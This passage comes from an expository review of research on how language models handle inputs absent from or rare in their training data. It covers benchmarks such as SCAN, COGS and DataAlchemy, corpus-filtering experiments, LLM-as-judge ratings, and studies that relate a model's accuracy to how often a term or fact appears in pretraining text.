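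*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, October 2025) reports the human ratings. At least two people rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria: no omissions, no additions, grammar and fluency. The table shows the average English ratings across all three versions for "no additions", which means that the text contains only information from the input.

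| System | How it writes | WebNLG inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Two large models, prompted with similar examples | 5.50 | 5.81 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Mistral 7B, a few facts at a time | 5.48 | 5.72 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 5.38 | 5.24 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 4.64 | 4.49 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.47 | 5.00 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a small model that rewrites the text | 4.50 | 4.12 |

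A seventh system, which used GPT-4, was not tested on new inputs. Of the four systems that wrote with language models throughout, two did better on the new inputs and two did slightly worse. The scores of both systems with rules fell further. In 2017, by contrast, hand-written templates did best on new categories, because people had written templates for the new properties. Rules for a property exist only if someone has written them, which probably explains both results.

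Changing the facts had the opposite effect. The ratings of the language-model systems fell moderately on counterfactual and fictional inputs, while RDFpyrealb's barely changed or even rose. Its texts were the least grammatical of all, but their average grammar rating rose from 4.32 on factual inputs to 4.38 on counterfactual ones and 4.62 on fictional ones. RDFpyrealb's rules insert a name in the same way whether or not it is real, and it has no memorized facts that could interfere with the input.

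The teams submitted these outputs in April 2024. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer errors of this kind, but the ratings don't show whether the remaining errors would still be more common on altered facts.

BLEU scores were misleading on the new inputs. Before the human ratings were available, Mille and colleagues concluded from automatic scores that all systems seemed to do worse on them. DCU-NLG-PBN's BLEU score fell from 29.08 on factual WebNLG inputs to 23.96 on new factual ones, but rose to 30.34 on new counterfactual ones, even though people rated the outputs for counterfactual inputs lower than those for factual inputs. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that the reference texts caused the problem. Crowd workers had written only one for each input, and a BLEU score depends on how closely an output happens to resemble it.

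The same problem could affect any comparison of BLEU scores between different sets of inputs, including the two halves of WebNLG 2017. In that case, UPF-FORGE's score dropped only slightly, so the references probably did not cause most of the gap. The GEM raters also gave the original human-written WebNLG texts an average of 5.43 for grammar, compared with 6.39 for the system with GPT-4, so resembling those texts is a doubtful goal for a strong model.

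### People and model judges

Four language models rated the same texts with the same instructions: OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its R1 model. The instructions stated that a text should follow its input even if the input was false.

The next table shows the average change in rating from the factual inputs for the four systems that used language models throughout. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

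| Criterion | Counterfactual, people | Counterfactual, models | Fictional, people | Fictional, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No omissions | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| No additions | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Fluency | −0.34 | −0.05 | −0.35 | 0.00 |

The model judges' scores dropped less than a third as much as people's scores did on counterfactual inputs, and only a tiny fraction as much on fictional ones. The model judges rated nearly everything very highly. Their average grammar scores for these four systems ranged from 6.66 to 6.98, which leaves little room to show differences in quality between good texts.

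The human ratings may not be accurate. Grammar suffered as much as accuracy, which is odd because the inputs had the same structure in all three versions. Raters may have marked sentences down because the names or claims seemed strange. They also agreed with each other less about grammar (0.47) and fluency (0.43) than about omissions (0.64) and additions (0.67), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

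The ratings for RDFpyrealb are evidence against this explanation. It received the same strange names, and people did not mark its grammar down. If strangeness alone had lowered the ratings, RDFpyrealb's should have fallen too, although they were already so low that a further drop might have been harder to see. The language-model systems probably did write worse texts about altered facts, but the true size of the drop could lie between the two sets of ratings.

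The judges were much better at ranking systems. For each criterion, the correlation between their ranking of six systems and the human ranking was 0.89 or 0.94. The three commercial judges cost less than $60 in total for all the English and Spanish texts. A developer might reasonably use such judges to choose the best of several systems, but could easily miss a drop in quality on unfamiliar inputs by relying on their scores.

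### How new the new inputs were

Language models did not get worse on the Wikidata inputs. Sedoc and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had all been exposed to Wikipedia, which generally covers the same facts. If so, the inputs were not new to the models, even though they were new to the competition.

The three versions allow a rough check of whether Wikipedia explains the advantage of the new inputs. Wikipedia could help with a real person's biography, but it contains nothing about Wonyer Lator. If it explains the advantage, the advantage should disappear when the names are invented. These are the average human ratings for "no additions", again for the four systems that wrote with language models throughout.

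| Version | WebNLG inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5.40 | 5.66 |
| Counterfactual | 5.06 | 5.17 |
| Fictional | 5.29 | 5.11 |

On this criterion, the generators scored higher on the new inputs than on the WebNLG ones when the facts were real, and lower when they were fictional. Scores on the counterfactual inputs, which combine real names with false facts, fell in between. The other three criteria show the same reversal between real and fictional facts. These results fit the explanation about Wikipedia, but the differences are small, and the two collections also differ in their properties, so something else could have produced them.

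The Wikidata inputs also had fairly familiar themes. All of them described people, and WebNLG already covers astronauts, athletes, artists and politicians. Seventeen of the 74 properties, including occupation, had a direct equivalent in DBpedia. The models' pretraining text is not public, so outside researchers cannot check how much it contributed to the results.

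## Experiments that withhold material from training

Researchers who train their own model know what its training text lacks. They can also train a second model that differs only in having seen the missing material. If the two models score a_filtered and a_full on the same test, then

Δ = a_filtered − a_full

estimates the effect of leaving the material out. If Δ is close to zero, the model managed without it.

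The comparison is fair only if nothing else differs. Taking sentences out shortens the training text, which can hurt a model whatever the sentences contain, so researchers usually add other text or shorten the full version to match. They also repeat each training run from several random starting points, because two runs on the same data can produce different scores. A single study may therefore need hundreds of models, so most are small, like the one Suresh and colleagues trained on stories without typos.

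### Commands made of familiar words

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks can do the same. They designed a small language called SCAN, with 13 English words that form 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for machine translation, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

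| Withheld from training | Best accuracy on the withheld commands |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

These are the best results from 180 network designs, averaged over repeated runs.

In the "jump" experiment, the networks saw the one-word command "jump" in about 10% of training steps. They also saw "run twice", "walk opposite left" and every other combination of the remaining verbs. To handle new commands containing "jump", they only had to treat it like "run". Generalizing from "turn left" was much easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump".

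The networks' internal vectors fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni measured how similar the vectors for different commands were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 with "look". The command closest to "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only 0.15, so the network had not learned that the two words were of the same sort.

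Adding a few examples to the training data helped a lot, though a person would not need any. With 8 combinations that included "jump", accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%. With 16 it was 77.8%, and with 32 it was 88.4%.

Some of the failures on long sequences happened because the networks stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still got many of the longest sequences wrong.

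"Jump" was almost a new word for these networks, so the test combined two difficulties, a new word and new combinations. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) used only words that its networks had seen often in training. The networks handled "jump around right" correctly after training on many examples of other verbs with "around right". They failed when they had seen "around" and "right" only separately and had to combine them.

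### Sentences with a new structure

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to English. A model has to translate sentences into logical formulas, and the test covers 21 types of gap in the training data. In some, a familiar word appears in a new role. For example, a model might see "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence in training and then have to interpret it as an object. In others, the structure is new. The training data has phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects.

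The networks were 96–99% accurate on new sentences of the trained types but only 16–35% accurate on the types withheld from training. New sentence structures were harder for them than familiar words in new roles. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) found that general-purpose networks scored close to zero on new structures, while a parser designed to build a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts scored close to 100%. The training data was therefore sufficient to solve the task for a system with the right assumptions built in.

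The scores also depended on how the formulas were written. COGS names the variables in a formula after the positions of words in the sentence, so a longer sentence can require numbers that the model has rarely or never written. *ReCOGS* (2023) rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning, and even ordinary networks then made some progress on the structures that had seemed impossible, although the revised test was still very hard.

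Later methods solved much of SCAN. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no clear pattern. In 2022 Arkil Patel and colleagues got near-perfect results on "jump" from standard networks by making simple changes to the training data, such as adding more verbs. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a stream of small tasks in which word meanings kept changing. Its error rate was below 1% on "jump" and on COGS words in new roles, but it still failed on longer sequences and new structures.

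In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that broke commands into parts. The model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including the long sequences. However, SCAN had been public since 2017, so the model may have seen it in training.

A high SCAN score is also weak evidence that a network will do well on other tasks. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed SCAN in *Jump to better conclusions*, so that networks had to turn actions into commands. Networks that did well on the original did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

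### Reasoning about strings of letters

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In principle, this should help with new combinations of familiar steps, because the model can handle them one at a time. Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) using DataAlchemy, an artificial set of tasks on strings of letters.

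Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on problems built from two main operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer. The researchers trained the models on some pairs of operations and tested them on others.

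| Difference between training and test | Steps and answer both correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Both operations familiar, but a new pair | 0.01% |
| One operation never seen in training | 0% |
| Neither operation seen in training | 0% |

The two zeros are weak evidence about reasoning, because a model has no way to learn what the marker F2 means if it never occurs in training. A person in the same position would also score zero. The new pair is a much fairer test, because the model had seen F1 followed by F1, F1 followed by F2, and F2 followed by F1 before it had to apply F2 twice.

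The model got the first step right every time but almost never reached the correct answer. An example from a related test shows how this can happen. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, then applied F2 as it had in training and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, since F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet and applying it twice restores the original letters.

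Reversing the order of the operations had the opposite effect. A model trained on F1 followed by F2 and tested on F2 followed by F1 got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. It had applied the operations in the order it was trained on, and these two give the same result in either order, so scoring only the final answers would have given the model 100%. When Zhao and colleagues used an operation for which the order matters, the model got every answer wrong too.

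Models failed similarly on lengths absent from their training data. Models trained on four-letter strings got none of the two-, three-, five- or six-letter strings right. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model returned four letters. Models trained on two-step problems also failed on problems with one or three steps. Zhao and colleagues improved performance on other lengths by grouping and cutting the training text to expose the model to a range of lengths.

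The models could handle new pairs after further training on only about 0.015% of the missing material. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly widens what the model covers. But a model that needs so few examples has probably already learned most of what the new pair requires, much like the SCAN networks that needed a few dozen examples of "jump".

### Grammar without examples

Experiments with ordinary English have had better results. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, removed grammatical constructions from a collection of Wikipedia text. One of their filters deleted every sentence whose subject contained a phrase like "of lights". They tested whether a model gave "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" a higher probability than "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model could learn the correct verb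 form from simpler subjects, such as "a sketch", and from objects that contain such phrases.

They used 15 filters and trained 160 models, each with about 67 million parameters. Half were transformers, the design behind today's language models, and half were recurrent networks, an older design. The transformers lost an average of 4.6 points on the constructions that the filters had removed, and the recurrent networks lost 5.4. The losses varied a lot. After training without subjects like "a sketch of lights", the recurrent networks lost 23.2 points on the matching test and the transformers lost 7.9.

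Some small drops in accuracy are uninformative because the models did badly even with the full text, so they had little accuracy to lose. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*) retrained the same kind of transformer on the full text. It scored only 31% on questions with words like "ever" and 55% on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", on tests where guessing gets 50%.

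Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied the rare construction in "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They removed the 2,448 examples they found in a training text of about 100 million words and replaced them with an equal amount of other text. A model passed a test item if it preferred the correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

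Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the items, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A model that ranked the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The 47% pass rate is well above both chance levels.

They also checked whether the search had missed examples. In a hand-checked sample, it found 17 of 18. They then replaced 300 of the examples in the training text with versions in a wrong word order, as if a search for that order had missed them. The results barely changed, so a few missed examples are unlikely to explain the 47%.

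To find out what the models had learned from, Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases. Some of these, like "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", treat a plural amount as a single thing, as "a beautiful five days" does. Models trained without them assigned a much lower probability to the unseen construction. Removing far more text at random had a smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, although they look more like the unseen construction.

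Dai and colleagues searched for such evidence without deciding in advance what it would look like. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sentence were missing. For sentence i, the estimated change in the model's penalty on the grammar test is

(1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g_i,

where N is the number of training sentences, g_i is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise its penalty on sentence i, and q is the same for the grammar test. H describes how the slope of the average training penalty changes as the parameters change. If g_i and q point in similar directions, learning the sentence also helps with the test. Dai and colleagues used an approximate and rescaled version of this formula, since computing H exactly is impractical for a network of this size.

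For each of the 15 constructions, the researchers set aside the sentences that contained it, then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and trained again. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The selected sentences often shared part of the construction's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with a test sentence about patients who "didn't investigate themselves", although the training sentence lacks the clause that separates the subject from the verb in the test sentence.

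This is good evidence that models learn grammar from related sentences, but they don't always do so. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences with made-up words to the training text in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* For some kinds of grammar, the models failed to learn how to use a made-up word even after seeing it in many sentences with the same structure as the test. Yang (2025) trained transformers on the kind and amount of language that children hear. The models generalised on five grammatical phenomena from as little as 10 million words, but less efficiently than children.

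The grammar tests were also easier to pass than SCAN and DataAlchemy. A model passes if it assigns even a slightly higher probability to the correct sentence than to a faulty one, and it does not have to write anything. In SCAN, one wrong action in a sequence of 40 makes the whole answer wrong. The scoring therefore explains part of the difference between the two groups of experiments.

### The effect of more varied training data

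Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied why some models learn a general rule while others learn facts about particular words. Their models saw a three-token example that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and then had to complete a second example with the same pattern. The tokens were arbitrary symbols, but if they were words, the answer after "cup tree cup, lamp road" would be "lamp", and after "cup tree tree, lamp road" it would be "road".

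Li and Webb then withheld particular combinations of token and role. In the most extreme version, half of the vocabulary appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. A model could then recognize ABB just by seeing that the third token was one that always played B, without comparing it with the earlier tokens. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two halves, so this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

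Models trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on ordinary test items but failed when the roles were reversed. Models with the same vocabulary but no fixed roles did well. With larger vocabularies, models handled the reversal even when each token had only one role in training. This is probably because learning the role of each of 10,000 tokens is much harder than learning to compare two tokens.

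Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the models. They computed the average internal activity at the third token for each pattern, replaced one average with the other, and measured how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer, which they call the flip rate. A high flip rate means the model represents the pattern separately from the tokens that make it up. The table gives the flip rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy.

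| Vocabulary | Number of patterns in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2 | 0% |
| 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
| 100 tokens | 10 | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

The models with small vocabularies were just as accurate on ordinary items, so their test scores did not show the difference. Their flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after they had solved the task. Network design mattered much less. Even a simple network without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate tokens to one another, reached a flip rate of 100% when its training data was varied enough.

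A lack of variety in the training data may also explain some of the earlier failures. SCAN has only three verbs that behave like "jump", so a model can easily learn them one by one, and Patel and colleagues solved the problem partly by adding more such verbs. DataAlchemy has 456,976 different four-letter strings but only a handful of operation pairs, so a model could see huge numbers of examples without learning that any operation can follow any other. Misra and Mahowald tested variety directly by training models with different halves of the examples of "a beautiful five days". Models usually learned the construction better from the half with more varied adjectives and nouns, although varying the numbers made little difference.

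These results suggest that developers should vary the part of the input that is likely to be new to users. More examples of the same few combinations may not help. But Li and Webb used two very simple tasks, and nobody has shown how much variety a large model would need for something like medical advice.

### Small models and artificial languages

Commercial models are thousands of times larger and learn from real text, so these results may not apply to them. To test the effect of size, Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and all of them failed in similar ways. They also fine-tuned two existing models on DataAlchemy. On a new pair of familiar operations, Llama 3 8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01%.

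The fine-tuning results are limited evidence against large models. The models went through about three million training examples in one rigid format, and F1 and F2 had no meaning for them outside it. The experiment therefore shows that narrow fine-tuning generalises poorly, even in a model with broad pretraining. It does not test whether a model can follow the operations when a user explains them in plain words, which a current model could probably do easily.

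A larger model isn't always more likely to learn the general rule. Li and Webb compared their usual 86-million-parameter model with one that had about half a million parameters. With a vocabulary of 50, the larger model solved the task sooner, but its flip rate at that point was 0% because it had enough capacity to use a shortcut first. The smaller model took longer and had a flip rate of 96%.

Other evidence suggests that experiments on small models understate what large ones can learn. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, researchers from Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere found that small models sometimes can't reliably learn rare tasks, however long they train, while larger ones can. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most influential training sentences for larger models had less wording in common with the test, so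 larger models may be better at learning from related material. But Dai and colleagues also cite a study in which training data affected small and large models in similar ways, which supports using small models to identify which data matters.

*Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) modified a transformer to do much better on SCAN, which uses an artificial language, and then tested it on translation. The modified model had no clear advantage when training text was plentiful, but it did better when text was scarce and when the test contained new combinations. SCAN therefore measures something that matters for real language, but mainly where training data is limited.

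Training models only on old documents withholds material without requiring an artificial language or a very small model. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have built Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models trained on text published before cutoff dates such as 1913. Because this withholds everything published after the cutoff, researchers could test how much of general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, the 1913 model can work out from the physics in its training data. They would have to check the documents' dates carefully, since a modern introduction to an old book could reveal the answer. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model of this size may not be able to do the physics of 1913 either.

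## Does accuracy follow how often something appears in the training text?

Withholding material means training a new model, which is rarely affordable at the size of commercial systems. If a developer has published an existing model's training text, researchers can instead count how often the key term, fact or task of each test item occurs in it. They then group items with similar counts and plot the model's accuracy for each group. Because counts range from one to many millions, a typical grouping is 1 to 10 occurrences, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on.

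When accuracy is plotted against frequency, a flat line means frequency makes no difference, while a rising line shows that the two increase together but not why. The missing mass estimates how often new items will appear overall, whereas a count measures how often one particular item appears in the training text. Most counts in these studies are above zero, so the results are mainly about rare items, and applying them to absent ones requires some extrapolation.

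### Searching trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes software that quickly counts how often a phrase appears in a huge text. It first builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the tokens that follow. This puts all the places where "youth club" begins next to each other. The software finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count. For RedPajama, a public collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 40 halvings, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for RedPajama. A later version, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses a compressed index.

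The counts are not always exact for the model being studied. According to *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), infini-gram mainly uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which turns some 64-token passages from OLMo 2 into 46 tokens. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) used a different tool in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* to count pairs of phrases in the same document, because infini-gram's approximate counts sometimes missed rare pairs.

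OLMoTrace works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (*OLMoTrace*, 2025) built it on infini-gram at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training text of its OLMo models. Starting at each word of the answer, the software finds the longest passage that occurs word for word in the training text, then discards passages that lie inside longer ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an answer about the singer Celine Dion, where one match was "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A match proves that the training text contained these words, but not that the model relied on the document they came from.

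### Numbers, facts and tasks

In 2022, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted numbers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. The research group EleutherAI had used it to train GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters. Razeghi and colleagues asked the model to multiply about 100 different numbers by each number from 1 to 50. They then computed

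Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth,

where the frequency is that of the first number. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the products right, and Δ was 77.6 points. For addition, it got 88.2% right and Δ was 16.8 points.

If a model had learned to multiply, its accuracy should not depend on how often a number appears in the training text. But frequent numbers are also likely to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Each tenth contained only about ten numbers, so a few easy ones could raise Δ considerably. This objection applies less to a comparison of 24 with 23, where accuracy still differed by more than 20 points. Neither number was new to the model, since even the "rare" numbers in the study occur millions of times in the Pile.

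Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. Counting only the name would include texts that mention Dante without giving his birthplace. They used entity-linking software, which recognises different names for the same person or place. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

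Kandpal and colleagues tested several models on trivia questions, including BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents in the training data to more than 55% on those with 10,000. These counts are rough. In a check of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of 10 may mean about three useful documents. They also discarded every question with a count of zero, assuming that the software had made a mistake, so their results cover rare facts but not facts with no precedent.

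They then tested whether the documents caused the difference. They picked 100 questions from each range of counts and deleted all the relevant documents from C4, a public collection of web text, which removed about 30% of it. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining text. It did much worse than a model trained on all of C4 when a question had lost many documents, but the two were about equally bad when a question had lost only a few. The model trained on less text also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall, so the deleted documents probably explain most of the drop.

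Tasks can be rare too. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of similar tasks and counted mentions of each task in C4. They used C4 as a stand-in because OpenAI has not published the models' training data.

| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | 95,942 | 76% | 80% |
| Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 15% | 32% |
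| Sort numbers in ascending order | 21,562 | 66% | 82% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | 31,378 | 58% | 80% |

Sorting backwards does not seem to be a problem in itself, since the models did almost equally well at sorting numbers in ascending and descending order, which are about equally common. Reverse alphabetical order may still simply be harder, as it is for people.

Ciphers give a cleaner comparison. GPT-4 had to decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It got 82% right for a shift of one and 76% for a shift of three, but only 2% for a shift of two. A shift of two can hardly be harder than both of its neighbours, but it is much rarer. People use a shift of one to explain the cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of three. Frequency did not always predict accuracy, however. The most common shift in C4 is 13, yet GPT-4 decoded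 only about half of those sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

### The slope in newer models

OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, largely closed the gap on these tasks. GPT-4 had succeeded 76% of the time when asked to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, but only 3% of the time when asked to use the second letters. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1 scored 100% with the first letters and 99.9% with the second.

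Scores that high would hide any difference between common and rare versions, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of some tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. Frequency still mattered, but a test of accuracy on easy items would have missed its effect.

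In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The training data is secret, so they used page views to estimate how common each fact is. This seems reasonable, because *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong correlation between the page views of 2,000 people, places and other things and how often they appear in a public training text.

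To check whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues showed it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the rest. They then asked four questions about each stored fact without showing the passage. A model passed if it usually answered all four correctly. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

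| Gemini 3 Pro | Least viewed | Most viewed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but often could not retrieve them. A wrong answer about an obscure fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training text. But all the facts tested are on Wikipedia, which doesn't cover much of what people ask about.

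Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 90% of a set of questions on obscure facts in a single run. Google has not published the model's size, but it is almost certainly far below 10¹⁸ parameters. Because the test included only obscure facts, it cannot measure how steeply accuracy rises with a fact's frequency in the training text.

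Longer answers still show a clear gap between popular and obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. For GPT-5, 74–88% of claims about the most popular subjects were supported, compared with 50–63% for the least popular. The drop was 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on the type of subject, and 21 to 33 points for the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

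*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports a different pattern for GPT-5.4. From the least to the most popular subjects, the share of known facts that the model produced rose from 34% to 47%, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. The model may have made more statements about popular subjects and got more of them wrong. So whether accuracy rises with popularity can depend on whether a tester counts the facts a model leaves out.

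Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran a controlled test on smaller models. They trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four public text collections and measured how well each collection's word frequencies matched those of a benchmark:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w).

Here Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the training text. The sum is low if the benchmark's common words are also common in training. On all ten benchmarks, models did better when the sum was lower. Nearly every benchmark word occurred in all four collections, so the models differed in how often they had seen the words.

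They also selected documents from a single collection to lower H for seven benchmarks, while keeping the amount of training the same. Average accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in H, but accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. This is good evidence that the choice of text matters, but weaker evidence that the words themselves do, because documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary probably also cover its subjects.

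### What else differs between rare and common items

Models are less accurate on rare facts, but not because those facts are harder to ask about or understand. Kandpal and colleagues tested people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text. These people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Difficulty can distort other results, though. Wang and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how often related phrases occurred together in the Pile. Small models scored below 10% on one of the middle groups, where guessing would give 25%, but that group contained more mathematics and reasoning.

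Rare subjects are also less well documented, so a checker may fail to find support for a true claim. In *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5 mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles, moving outwards from a starting topic. The share of claims confirmed by a check fell from 94% one step from that topic to 56% six steps away. But across a random sample of articles, the check found only 1.2% of claims false and could not verify 30.5%. Much of the fall may therefore reflect a lack of evidence.

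Braslavski and colleagues' results show roughly how much this matters. When they gave the checker more Wikipedia pages, GPT-5's score on obscure rivers rose from 50% to 53%, while its score on popular ones fell from 74% to 66%. The gap shrank from 24 points to 13, although GPT-5's answers had not changed. The extra pages may have confused the checker about popular rivers, so the true gap could be anywhere from 13 to 24 points.

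Shared names can also distort the results. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. If a model describes the famous one when the question is about the one in Argentina, the tester will record that the model lacks the fact, but the model may have answered wrongly because the question was ambiguous.

A model can also reach the right answer by relying on frequency instead of the relevant facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the small model OLMo 2 1B relied mainly on how often each name occurred. This often gives the right answer, since people write more about large countries, but it fails for a small country that is often in the news.

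Finally, exact counts miss paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method.

### Learning from procedures

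Counting matches may also be the wrong way to look for precedents if a model has learned a general method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions, which Dai and colleagues applied to grammar, to estimate which training documents affected a model's answers. They ranked five million documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

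The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the five million documents. The influential documents for these questions often explained or applied the same procedure with other numbers, sometimes in program code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

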